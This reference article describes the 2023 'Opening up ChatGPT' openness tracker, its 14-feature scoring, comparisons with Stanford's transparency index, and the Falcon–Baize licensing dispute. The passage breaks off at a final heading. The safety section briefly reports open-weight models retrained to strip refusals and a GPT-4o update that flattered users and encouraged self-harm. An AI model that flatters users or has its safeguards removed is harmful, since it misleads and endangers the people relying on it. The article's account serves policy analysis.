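# "Opening up ChatGPT": the 2023 openness tracker that became the European Open Source AI Index

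## What was the tracker, and why did its authors make it?

"Opening up ChatGPT" was a research project that graded AI text generators on how much their developers had disclosed about how they were made. It began in 2023 at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, a few months after the American company OpenAI released the chat program ChatGPT while disclosing very little about its training. Other groups soon released similar text generators and called them open. Some had published almost everything that went into their system, while others had published little more than a file that let people run it. The project's public table, the tracker, showed these differences for each part of a system until the European Open Source AI Index replaced it in 2025.

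Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, three members of the university's Centre for Language Studies, did the work. Their six-page paper, *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), described 15 systems as they stood in June of that year. They presented it in July in Eindhoven, at a conference on conversational user interfaces. A data repository held the grading criteria and a more current list of models. The tracker was on GitHub, a site where programmers share and jointly edit code. Anyone could propose a new entry or a correction by editing a small text file and submitting the change for review. The only funder listed in the acknowledgements is the Dutch Research Council, a public body that paid for the research through a grant to Dingemanse.

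New models were appearing every month, so a printed survey would be out of date almost immediately. Radboud University's press announcement, *'Open' alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise*, therefore presents the paper mainly as a call to keep tracking them. The authors left performance comparisons to existing leaderboards.

### How developers build a chat model

Developers build a chat model in several stages, and each stage produces something they can publish or withhold. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) later illustrated this with BloomZ, from the BigScience research collaboration, and Llama 2, from Meta, both of which their makers called open source.

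Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the web, and filtering out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict this text. Whenever it predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. These strengths are the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage of text but has not been specifically trained to answer requests. At this point a developer can publish the training text (or at least a description of it), the training code, and the weights. The makers of BloomZ released the training code and documented the data in detail. Meta released only scripts for running Llama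 2, and described its data as a new mix "from publicly available sources".

The next step is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the base model further on examples of requests with suitable responses, so that it learns to answer. A developer can make this step open by publishing the examples. BloomZ's are in a documented public collection called xP3. Some developers use another model instead of people to write the examples, which are then called synthetic data.

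Many chat models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer uses these judgements to derive a reward function, which scores new answers, and trains the model to produce answers that score well. Meta used more than a million such comparisons for Llama 2, made by people following the company's guidelines, and did not release them. Liesenfeld and colleagues consider this stage the most important in a chat model because it accounts for much of the model's persuasiveness and involves so much human labour.

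The last step is release. A company can offer only a chat page, let other programs send requests to the model over the internet through an interface called an API, or make the weights available for download. It also chooses a licence and decides how much to document. Two standard documents are the model card, which describes the model and its evaluation, and the data sheet, which describes the training data. BloomZ has both. Llama 2 has a thin model card and no data sheet, and Meta asked users to fill in a form before downloading the weights.

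A model is open weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else its developer withholds. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserved "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. Companies have often called their models open source when they were only open weight. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this open-washing, which means claiming credit for openness while withholding most of what it requires.

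### The case for openness

Liesenfeld and colleagues begin with two AI systems that relied on shared data. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, was trained on 3.2 million images that Princeton researchers had labelled and shared. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on structures that biologists had deposited in a public archive over half a century. Even so, sharing was uncommon in AI research. The authors cite a 2018 survey of 400 papers by Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo, who found that researchers had shared test data for about a third of the papers and source code for 8%.

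Openness allows scrutiny as well as reproducible research. Outsiders who can see a dataset can document its problems, and such audits have sometimes led to a dataset's withdrawal. Closed development, the authors argue, lets companies hide exploitative labour practices, privacy problems and doubtful copyright. In teaching, open systems let students study how a text generator works, whereas a chat page only lets them try out prompts. Dingemanse went further in the university's announcement. He called ChatGPT in its present form "unfit for responsible use in research and teaching" and said its users were supplying OpenAI with free labour.

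The remaining argument is about dependence on a single supplier, with OpenAI's Codex as a recent example. Researchers had been able to use Codex, a model for writing program code, through the company's API since 2021. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that access would end that Thursday. Liesenfeld and colleagues wrote that this undercut "at one blow the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers". Nobody outside OpenAI had the model's weights, so other researchers could not rerun their experiments on it.

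The figure of 100 is rough because it comes from searching a library of language-technology papers for "openai-davinci-002", and OpenAI used "davinci-002" in the names of both Codex and a general text model. The newsletter AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* gives a similar number, 96 computer-science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract, which the newsletter's writers thought was an undercount. Neither search shows how many of those papers had findings that depended on Codex.

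The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that Codex had been a free, limited beta from the start. It also reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave way after the criticism and promised that researchers would keep access. The 2023 paper omits this reversal. The omission matters, but less than it seems, because researchers had to apply through a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and the access was for "a limited period of time", as AI Snake Oil pointed out. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, the programmer Willison (2023) thought the short notice was shaking people's confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on. Even with the reversal included, the episode supports the authors' point about dependence, because OpenAI could end, restore and ration access as it liked.

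Downloadable weights alone would have saved the Codex experiments, so that case doesn't support the demand for open training data. Weights help little if a researcher wants to know what a model learned from, or who labelled its answers and on what terms. That requires the data and the documentation. The authors combine these arguments under one word, but the difference between them becomes important when discussing safety.

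### What existed before

In early 2023, people looking for an alternative to ChatGPT could consult crowd-sourced lists on GitHub, such as "Awesome Totally Open ChatGPT", but these were collections of links with no systematic grading. Academic surveys compared what models could do, such as how well they wrote code. Model cards and data sheets did cover disclosure, but developers fill them in for their own models, and Liesenfeld and colleagues noted that companies had been slower than academics to adopt them.

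The closest related work was *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The paper replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, a hosted chat page, an API, downloadable, and fully open. Each more open level makes outside research and audits easier but risks harder to control. Staged release means releasing a model gradually while watching for abuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four sizes over nine months. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

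Solaiman's scale places a whole system at one point, according to how its developer released it. The Radboud group was concerned almost entirely with systems between "downloadable" and "fully open", where a developer releases the weights and may or may not say anything about the data. The tracker graded different aspects of these systems' openness separately.

### Safety as a reason for closedness

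Solaiman had treated the risks of release as a serious consideration, but Liesenfeld and colleagues gave them only one sentence, in brackets. They wrote that companies like OpenAI sometimes offer "AI safety" as a "pretext" for closedness, and that this is hard to take seriously when the companies' own public products already do harm. Dingemanse said in the announcement that talk of "so-called existential risk" distracts from present harms such as false statements, biased output and spam.

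This argument is incomplete because it concerns the companies' motives, and a company can have a self-serving motive for saying something true. Harm from closed products also doesn't show that open ones would do less harm. These flaws in the argument perhaps mattered little in practice in mid-2023, because open models were so weak. By September 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) could cite an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

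The case for withholding weights is that a developer cannot take them back once they are released, and anyone who has them can retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the first point with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then restored the earlier version after outside testers found the new one flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues also argue that enough retraining can remove the safeguards from any model, so developers can at best make removing them laborious. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable refusals,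 and report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. That harm is already happening and comes from open weights, which makes Dingemanse's distinction between speculative and current dangers hard to maintain.

"Pretext" is also a poor description of some of the people now making the safety case. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases its models' weights. They list loss of oversight, removable safeguards and irreversible release among the hazards, but add that misuse of the largest models is mostly a danger from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes so much computing power. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried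 that in biology attackers may move much faster than defenders. Anthropic has a stake because it sells closed models, but Amodei asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and rejected a ban on open weights. OpenAI, the company the tracker's authors had in mind, was by then opposed to restricting open-weight models. It signed a letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and others urging Washington not to do so, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

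None of this settles whether a given release is a good idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one possible approach, asking how much a release adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other technologies, but notes that this is complex in practice and that small additions can add up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, while others might hinder open science or concentrate power if they were closed.

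The two sides are mostly talking about different components. The safety case is overwhelmingly about weights, while the authors' case, Codex aside, is about training data, the human feedback behind RLHF, and documentation. The danger of releasing weights is not a reason to withhold a data sheet, or an account of who rated the answers and what they were paid. Solaiman's inventory supports this. It lists intellectual property, consent and privacy as reasons to withhold materials that help outsiders analyse risks, such as documentation of the data. It lists misuse as a reason only for materials that help someone rebuild the model, such as training code. The charge that safety is a pretext is therefore weak when applied to closed weights, but much stronger when applied to silence about data and labour.

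Safety researchers can use that information too. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the more promising protections for open-weight models, but Casper and colleagues complain that they can't compare results precisely because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered. They want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

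Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conceded in 2024 that full openness can do harm and that some assessment should happen in private. Their example was a dataset that might contain child sexual abuse material, which it would be plainly wrong to publish before checking. But they argued that a company releasing a finished product, especially one it advertises as open source, should still have to disclose its data fully and should not avoid this by "hand-waving to safety concerns". They did not say who would do the private checking or who would decide which datasets qualify for it.

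## How did the tracker measure openness?

To enter the 2023 survey, a text generator had to be a large language model further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its makers had to aim for some degree of openness. Liesenfeld and colleagues left out Google's Bard, which was as undocumented as ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Bing, which only passed requests on to an OpenAI model. They included small and unfinished projects as long as these were open, adequately documented and under an open-source licence.

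By 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had switched to searching the web for text generators that their developers marketed as open source, and grading those. This suits a project about open-washing, since the assessors check the same claim that got a system into the table. But it leaves out companies that release weights without calling them open, so the table doesn't represent AI systems in general. ChatGPT was included only as a closed reference point.

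### Fourteen features and three levels

In the 2023 paper, the tracker measures openness using 13 features in three groups. Five concern availability: the source code, the base model's training data, the base model's weights, the RLHF data and the tuned model's weights. Six concern documentation: the licence, the code documentation, the description of the architecture, a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), a peer-reviewed paper and a data sheet. Two concern access: a software package and an API.

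The later version added the model card, bringing the total to 14 features. It also relabelled the RLHF features "RL" to cover other kinds of instruction tuning. The licence also changed category, and is listed under availability in the tracker's last table but under access in the appendix of the 2024 paper. Changing a feature's category doesn't affect the score, because all features count equally.

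The tracker marks each feature of a model as open, partial or closed. The definitions below are condensed from the 2024 appendix and mention two families of licence. Licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, place almost no restrictions on users. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow free use but forbid certain harmful applications.

| Feature | Open | Partial | Closed |
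|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | All code for data processing and training is public | Some is public | None is public |
| Base model data | All is open for inspection | Some is open | None is open |
| Base model weights | Weights are public and the training procedure is fully open | One or the other is not fully open | Neither is open |
| Instruction-tuning data | All is open for inspection | Some is open | None is open |
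| Tuned model weights | Fully open | Open for limited inspection | Not open |
| Licence | An OSI or RAIL licence covers the whole system | Such a licence covers part of it | Unclear, or some other licence |
| Code documentation | Covers every component | Covers some components | None |
| Architecture | Full account of the architecture and training set-up | Partial account | No account |
| Preprint | Covers all parts of the system | Covers some parts | None |
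| Peer-reviewed paper | Covers all parts, including data and tuning | Covers some parts | None |
| Model card | Comprehensive | Partial | None |
| Data sheet | Comprehensive account of how the developer collected and curated the data | Partial account | None |
| Package | Versioned release in a public software index | User-oriented code or web interface only | None |
| API | Unrestricted | Commercial or restricted | None |

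The licence rule was stricter in 2023. A system counted as open only if it was fully under "a true open-source licence", so a RAIL licence could get a partial mark at most.

Most image generators have no instruction-tuning stage, so Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced the two tuning features with watermarking and the filtering of users' prompts. A developer gets the full mark for documenting that its images carry no watermark. The framework measures disclosure, so a high score is not evidence that a system is safe.

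### How a mark got into the table

The table was built from text files, one for each model, written in YAML, a simple format of labelled lines. Contributors submitted a new or corrected file to Liesenfeld and colleagues as a pull request, a proposed change that they could accept or refuse. Once they accepted it, the public table updated automatically.

A contributor proposed a mark for each feature and supplied evidence, usually a link to the developer's documentation, a preprint or source code. An expert in the field reviewed the contribution before publication. Every cell of the table linked to its evidence, so readers could check the marks.

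The assessors counted only information from the developer. If outsiders worked out what data a model was trained on, the developer got no credit. This is right for a measure of disclosure, but it meant the assessors had to rely on the developer's account being true.

### From marks to a score

Let x₁ to x₁₄ be a model's marks on the 14 features, with 1 for open, 0.5 for partial and 0 for closed, and let w₁ to w₁₄ be the weights of those features. The score is

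S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₄x₁₄.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse set every weight to 1, so the maximum is 14. In the tracker's last table, BloomZ scores 12.0 and Llama 2 Chat 3.0:

| Feature | BloomZ | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1 | 0 |
| Base model data | 1 | 0 |
| Base model weights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Instruction-tuning data | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned model weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Licence | 0.5 | 0 |
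| Code documentation | 1 | 0 |
| Architecture | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preprint | 1 | 0.5 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 1 | 0 |
| Model card | 1 | 0.5 |
| Data sheet | 1 | 0 |
| Package | 0 | 0 |
| API | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 12.0 | 3.0 |

Llama 2's total is made up of six half marks. Two are for weights that users could download only after filling in Meta's form. The other four are for an architecture description spread across corporate websites and a preprint, the preprint itself, a model card with little detail, and an API that required users to sign up. BloomZ's makers had described their system in several peer-reviewed papers, one of which estimated the carbon footprint of its training. Anyone could use the model through Petals, an open API. Neither developer had published a package in a software index, so both models get zero for packaging.

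The two half marks for BloomZ are harder to explain. The table gives its tuned weights 0.5, although the 2024 paper describes them as openly available. The licence mark seems to follow the 2023 rule. BloomZ's code is under Apache 2.0, which the OSI approves, but its weights are under a RAIL licence. In a guide to BloomZ and Llama, Dingemanse (2024) points out that neither model is fully under an OSI-approved licence. That would justify half a mark under the 2023 rule, but the 2024 definition accepts RAIL licences as open. Based on the published definitions and the paper's description, BloomZ should have 13.0.

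ChatGPT's 0.5 is for a preprint, presumably the one in which OpenAI outlined its method of tuning with human feedback. It gets nothing for its API, although the definition gives 0.5 for a commercial API and the 2023 paper mentions programs that use ChatGPT through OpenAI's API. These slips are small compared with the nine-point gap between BloomZ and Llama 2, but they matter for models with closer scores.

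### Do the weights matter?

BloomZ scores at least as high as Llama 2 on all 14 features, so no choice of positive weights could put Llama 2 ahead.

The order of other pairs depends more on how the features are weighted. OpenChat 3.5, from Tsinghua University, scores 9.5, and Dolly, from the American company Databricks, scores 8.5. OpenChat gets zero for both kinds of training data, partly because its developers built it on a model from the French company Mistral, which had not disclosed its own data. Dolly gets full marks for both. OpenChat still scores higher overall, mainly because of its tuned weights and a peer-reviewed paper. If the two training-data features counted double, Dolly would rise to 10.5 and OpenChat would stay at 9.5. Dolly ranks higher whenever each data feature counts more than one and a half times as much as any other feature. These calculations do not appear in either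 of the project's papers.

Equal weighting also produces some odd results. A preprint and a peer-reviewed paper together count as much as all the data that went into a model, and a software package counts as much as the base model's training set. In the last table, Meta's Llama 3 scores 2.5 and Llama 3.1 scores 4.0, and one point of that 1.5-point difference comes from a package. Both models score zero for base data and tuning data.

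Some features overlap, so a developer can lose marks twice for the same omission. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse score code documentation separately from the availability of code, which is reasonable when the code is public. When it isn't, the documentation score follows from the availability score. All 14 systems with zero for source code in the last table, including ChatGPT, also have zero for code documentation.

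Liesenfeld and Dingemanse anticipated much of this. They chose equal weights "for simplicity and transparency" and said that other choices were possible. Someone who needs to know exactly what a model learned from, for instance, might give the data features more weight. Later evidence from music technology supports Liesenfeld and Dingemanse. In *MusGO*, Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) describe a survey in which Roser Batlle-Roca and colleagues asked researchers in that field what mattered to them in a music generator. The researchers rated code, model weights and documentation as more essential than an API or a package, and Batlle-Roca's team split its features into essential and desirable ones. Kalra and Dingemanse said they were also exploring different weights for different domains.

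The researchers also compared the total score with three cruder summaries. The first divides the scale into grades, like the European Union's energy labels for household appliances. The second sets a single threshold and calls everything above it open, which they considered a gross oversimplification. The third judges a model by only one of the 14 features, such as its licence or weights. They thought this was the most reductive method and among the most effective for open-washing. By their count, almost half of the text generators looked open when judged only by weights, but only a handful did when judged only by instruction-tuning data. The difference is smaller in the tracker's last table, where 24 of the 45 models other than ChatGPT have full marks for base weights and 16 for tuning data.

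They warned that people game metrics, and called their own comparison "a manual for lobbyists and the means to counter them". They predicted that companies would argue for giving the most weight to whatever was easiest to disclose. The warning is fair, but it also applies to the equal-weight score, as the point for a package shows. Publishing every mark was the better defence, because readers who disliked the weights could change them and recalculate, as with Dolly and OpenChat. A grade or a yes/no label alone would have hidden the information they needed to do so.

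### How reliable were the marks?

Recalculation helps only if the underlying marks are sound. The levels are coarse, so a partial mark for data could mean that a developer had published nearly all of it or very little. Assessors had to use judgement to choose between levels, and neither paper reports how often two assessors, working separately, gave the same mark. That omission matters because the method relies on what its creators call "evidence-based expert judgements".

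The table allows a rough check of consistency, because many developers built on the same base model and their entries should agree about it. The nine entries based on Llama 2 all have a partial mark for base weights and zero for base data. But the five based only on Meta's earlier LLaMA do not all have the same mark for base weights. Vicuna's is open, WizardLM-7B's is closed, and those of Koala, StableVicuna and Stanford Alpaca are partial. Some of this variation may reflect differences in what each project itself released, which would mean the assessors weren't all answering the same question.

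The definition of that feature probably didn't help, since it combines the weights with the openness of the training procedure. Mistral's Mixtral has full marks for base weights and zero for source code, which the definition seems to rule out. The assessors evidently graded the weights alone, which departs from the definition but is more sensible.

Five models are tied at 4.0 and three at 9.5, so raising one mark by half a point would put a model above those it is tied with. The order within such a group means very little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more meaningful, because it would take many errors in the same direction to produce it.

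### The problem of training data

The tracker's assessment was weakest for training data, the feature its authors cared about most. They conceded that this part was "relatively superficial". They found that even the developers of the most open models described their data instead of sharing it directly, sometimes because of licences. These developers gave little detail about how they had cleaned the text or fed it into training. Some developers also train in several rounds or add data from users' conversations, which makes it even harder to establish what a model learned from.

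So a system could in practice earn a full mark for "open for inspection" with a good description. This complicates the case for giving data more weight, because the score would then depend more on the marks that the assessors could verify least.

In *Assessing data transparency*, Blankvoort (2026) distinguishes four things a developer might disclose about a dataset. A list of sources helps people who want to know whose rights are involved. The exact mixture is mainly useful for theoretical evaluation, and the filtering method for replication. Other developers need the full dataset to build on the work. The successor index accepts any one of the four as satisfactory, and Blankvoort admits that an "open-data" model may therefore lack what a particular user needs. For example, a precise account of how the developer filtered a dataset doesn't help someone check it for copyrighted books. Blankvoort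 also warns against taking a dataset's licensing claims at face value, since openly licensed collections can contain copyrighted material.

### A different measure: Stanford's index

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more topics than the tracker. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 what happens after release. Twenty of the 100 are about data alone, including what the company paid its data workers and what instructions it gave them. The tracker has three features for data, including the data sheet. It treats energy use as one of several details under the architecture feature, and does not cover government contracts or protection for whistleblowers.

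The Stanford team grades a company's disclosures about its flagship model, and open weights are worth only one point in 100, so a company can do well with a closed model. Writer, which sells closed models to businesses, is in the top three with AI21 Labs and IBM, which has the highest score at 95. The average score is 40.69, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, average only 30. Among the six companies that Stanford has assessed every year, Meta now comes last, just behind OpenAI. In the tracker's last table, by contrast, every Llama model is well ahead of ChatGPT. The two rankings cover different models and dates, and they also measure different things. The tracker gives credit for releasing components that people can use and inspect, while most of Stanford's points are for information about the company's conduct.

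The two projects also collect evidence differently. Seven of the 13 companies wrote reports for Stanford, and the team gathered the information on the other six itself. Company reports can reveal facts that are not in public documents, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that write their own score considerably higher, so the score partly measures effort. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse objected in 2024 that Stanford did not open individual data points to "scrutiny or contestation". This was only partly fair, because Stanford had sent the first edition's scores to the companies for rebuttal. But only the companies had that right of reply, whereas anyone with a GitHub account could challenge a mark in the tracker.

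Both projects changed their criteria. Stanford's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues present as a decline in transparency. But they had also rewritten the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes making several of them stricter, which may explain part of the fall. The tracker's features barely changed in two years, but its definition of an open licence did, and BloomZ's half mark stayed the same.

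## What did the 2023 survey find?

*Opening up ChatGPT* covers 15 projects as of June 2023, all of which had appeared in the previous six months. Liesenfeld and colleagues found them through academic search engines and public code repositories. They judged every project significantly more open than ChatGPT, but many lacked documented training data, shared tuning data and a scientific paper. Developers were also starting to train their models on text generated by other models.

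### Two kinds of project

The first kind of project was small. Its developers published source code and little else, built on somebody else's language model, and usually offered no API or chat page. Some of these projects had good documentation, and some used only open base models. Liesenfeld and colleagues thought these projects were useful for learning how such systems work, even if they performed poorly.

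A handful of projects had larger organisations behind them and tried to match the features of ChatGPT. Two of these topped the ranking. One was xmtf, BigScience's package of BloomZ and a related model called mT0. BigScience had trained the underlying model, Bloom, on almost 500 datasets totalling 1.6 terabytes of text and code in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The other was Open Assistant, from the non-profit LAION. Volunteers had supplied its tuning data through a website, and LAION published the data as oasst1.

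Both projects did well because they released something from every stage of development. In the tracker's last table, each has full marks for source code, base data, base weights and tuning data. Both were still near the top of the European index in August 2026, 18 months after Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced it.

The paper also mentions that several projects were less open than they first seemed, and that many of these were "merely wrappers of closed models". This is puzzling because the entry rules excluded programs that only passed requests to ChatGPT. The paper doesn't name these projects or give their number.

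### Inherited training data

Pre-training costs too much for most small teams, so they tune an existing base model. If its developer never documented the training data, the teams can't document it either. Many of the 2023 projects used Meta's LLaMA, whose training dataset Meta had not released.

*Opening up ChatGPT* criticised inherited data as both undocumented and "of dubious legality". Open Assistant shows that these are separate problems. Its base model, Pythia, came from the research group EleutherAI, which trained it on The Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text. Anyone could inspect The Pile, but its legal status was unclear. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, classed its licence as unknown and traced it through to 2,139 applications on GitHub.

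Developers now have more ways to avoid the problem. The American institute Ai2 trains its OLMo models from scratch, and the first one got full marks for both kinds of training data in the tracker's last table. OLMo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss model, are both near the top of the index. But Ai2 also makes Tülu, which is built on Llama 3.1, so anything Meta left undisclosed about Llama is undisclosed for Tülu too. At least 17 index entries from developers other than Meta list a Llama model as their base.

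Some developers who train their own base models release only part of the data. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) trained their largest model on more than 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but published only a 600-billion-token extract from their web data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon* entry still lists only a small sample of the base data, and no training code, for a Falcon model from May 2025. Jewitt and colleagues cite a finding that 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's metadata. This understates disclosure, since a developer may describe the data in a paper instead, but the 2023 finding still holds for much of the field.

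### Unshared tuning data

According to the paper's abstract, "few" projects shared their instruction-tuning data. This somewhat overstates how rare sharing was, because according to the discussion section "at best half" of the projects did, which would be up to seven of the 15.

The main obstacle was the cost of human labour, which small teams could rarely afford. The survey called the lack of human-produced training data a major bottleneck for their models. Databricks got around this by asking its own staff. TechTalks' *A look at open-source alternatives to ChatGPT* (2023) describes how the company turned the work into a kind of game involving 5,000 employees and released the resulting 15,000 examples with its Dolly 2.0 model.

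The paper calls all of this "RLHF data", which is misleading. BigScience tuned BloomZ, the top-ranked project, on a large collection of tasks and did not use human ratings of its answers, so it had no RLHF data to share. Its credit must be for the tuning examples. The survey is therefore much better evidence about tuning data in general than about how many developers released people's judgements of a model's answers.

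Public tuning data is no longer so scarce, but much of it has legal problems. *Multi-SFT* (2026) describes the making of a tuning collection in five European languages. Its compilers considered 59 datasets outside mathematics and coding, and rejected 45 because of their licences or origins. Some developers still describe their tuning data without releasing it. The index entry for the 2025 Falcon model, for instance, points only to a description in a preprint.

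### Few papers and no peer review

Most of the projects followed what the authors called the corporate "release by blog post" model. The survey found some preprints but no peer-reviewed papers. The authors worried that developers who routinely skip peer review escape critical scrutiny.

Timing partly explains this finding. The projects were at most six months old, and peer review often takes longer than that. The paper on Baize, a chat model discussed below, was a preprint in April 2023 and appeared at a major language-technology conference in December. Open Assistant's data paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* by Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, appeared in the 2023 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

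Timing doesn't explain everything, though. In the tracker's last table, BloomZ and OpenChat have full marks for a peer-reviewed paper, ChatGLM-6B has half a mark, and the other 42 models have zero. At least one of those zeros looks wrong, because Open Assistant has one despite its NeurIPS paper. Preprints had become common by then, and 27 of the 45 models have at least half a mark for one. The 2025 Falcon model, for example, has a preprint but no peer-reviewed paper.

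### Synthetic data

Developers could use synthetic data to avoid the cost of human labour. The survey's two examples were Self-Instruct, a dataset derived from OpenAI's GPT-3, and Baize, whose developers generated their data with ChatGPT. For the second version of Baize, they also used ChatGPT instead of human raters. Baize produced four answers to each question, ChatGPT ranked them, and the developers trained Baize on the best one.

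Liesenfeld and colleagues described this as "parasitizing on the human labour encoded in source models" and said that nobody knew what it would do at scale. It also makes openness harder to measure. Anyone can read every conversation in Baize's data, but can't learn from it who rated ChatGPT's answers or what OpenAI paid them. So a developer can get credit for open tuning data when the most important part of the data's history is closed.

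Tuning on synthetic data has since become common. The tracker's last table labels the tuning data of 16 of its 45 models as wholly or partly synthetic. *Multi-SFT* reports that many datasets with permissive licences pair human-written prompts with answers from proprietary models, whose terms restrict commercial use. Its compilers dealt with this partly by generating new answers with models whose licences allowed it, so they still used synthetic text.

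### Falcon and Baize

The paper's main example of legal complications involves Falcon-40B-instruct, a chat model from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi.

For *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) took about 55,000 questions each from Quora and Stack Overflow and gave them to ChatGPT one at a time as topics. They prompted ChatGPT to write both sides of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant until the person had nothing left to ask. This produced 111,500 dialogues for about $100 in API fees. They then used the dialogues, together with data from Stanford Alpaca, to tune LLaMA.

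The project's GitHub page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, puts the code under the GPL, an open-source licence, but reserves the data and weights for research and says that commercial use is "strictly prohibited". The paper lists the data licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use.

TII uploaded Falcon-40B-instruct on 25 May 2023, according to its *falcon-40b-instruct Commit History* (2023). TII's model card, *Falcon-40B-Instruct*, says the model was tuned on 150 million tokens from Baize, mixed with a little of TII's own web data. *Falcon Ascends* reports that TII at first asked for a 10% fee on commercial uses that earned more than $1 million. On 31 May TII switched to Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and its *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) invited both commercial and research use.

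Liesenfeld and colleagues said that this was "in direct violation of Baize's prohibition against commercial use". The conference had accepted their paper on 26 May, one day after TII uploaded the model, and the footnote on Falcon is dated 7 June, so they must have added the accusation after peer review. They also applied it to the whole "Falcon family", although Baize's makers list only the two instruct models as using Baize's data. Radboud University was more careful in its announcement, which named Falcon-40B-instruct and said that the model's makers "encourage commercial uses".

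Users also noticed the mismatch. On the model's Hugging Face page, psinger asked in *Question about Apache 2.0 license* how Apache 2.0 could apply to a model trained on Baize, and in *Is this model commercially usable?* AayushShah raised the same doubt. TII does not seem to have answered the point publicly. When jdpressman asked in *Ambiguous License* about an old licence file left beside a Falcon model, TII confirmed that Apache 2.0 applied, but Baize did not come up. Baize's makers, Xu and colleagues, seem to have been pleased. They pointed out that Falcon-40B-instruct was first on Hugging Face's leaderboard in June 2023 and took this as evidence that their data worked.

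The facts are therefore clear. TII trained on data that its makers had closed to commercial use, then offered the model for commercial use. Whether TII broke the law is much less certain, for several reasons:

- TII gave the model away, and the businesses that used it never handled the Baize data. TII could argue that its own use was research, although the fee it first asked for weakens that argument.
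- A dataset's licence may not bind a model trained on the data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch project that excludes non-commercial data from its corpus, but its compilers say they are taking the conservative side where the law is unclear.
- A Creative Commons licence depends on copyright, and it is doubtful whether anyone owns the copyright in conversations that ChatGPT wrote.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that OpenAI's terms also forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. This may be more of a problem for Baize's makers, who called the API, than for TII, which only downloaded the resulting data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of dataset licences, marked datasets containing OpenAI output with a warning that this "may or may not" affect commercial use. Falcon's first licence, reproduced from TII (2023), counted any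 model trained on Falcon's output as a derivative work, a standard that would make Falcon-40B-instruct a derivative of ChatGPT.

"Direct violation" is too strong, because the paper states a legal conclusion without arguing for it. But the paper was right that the word "open" hid a real conflict between the two sets of terms, and such conflicts are common. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that non-commercial terms carried over from a dataset to the model trained on it in only 20.7% of cases. The study compared licence labels, so the other cases are not all breaches. But a business that checked only the model's label would have missed the possible conflict.

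### What a sample of 15 can support

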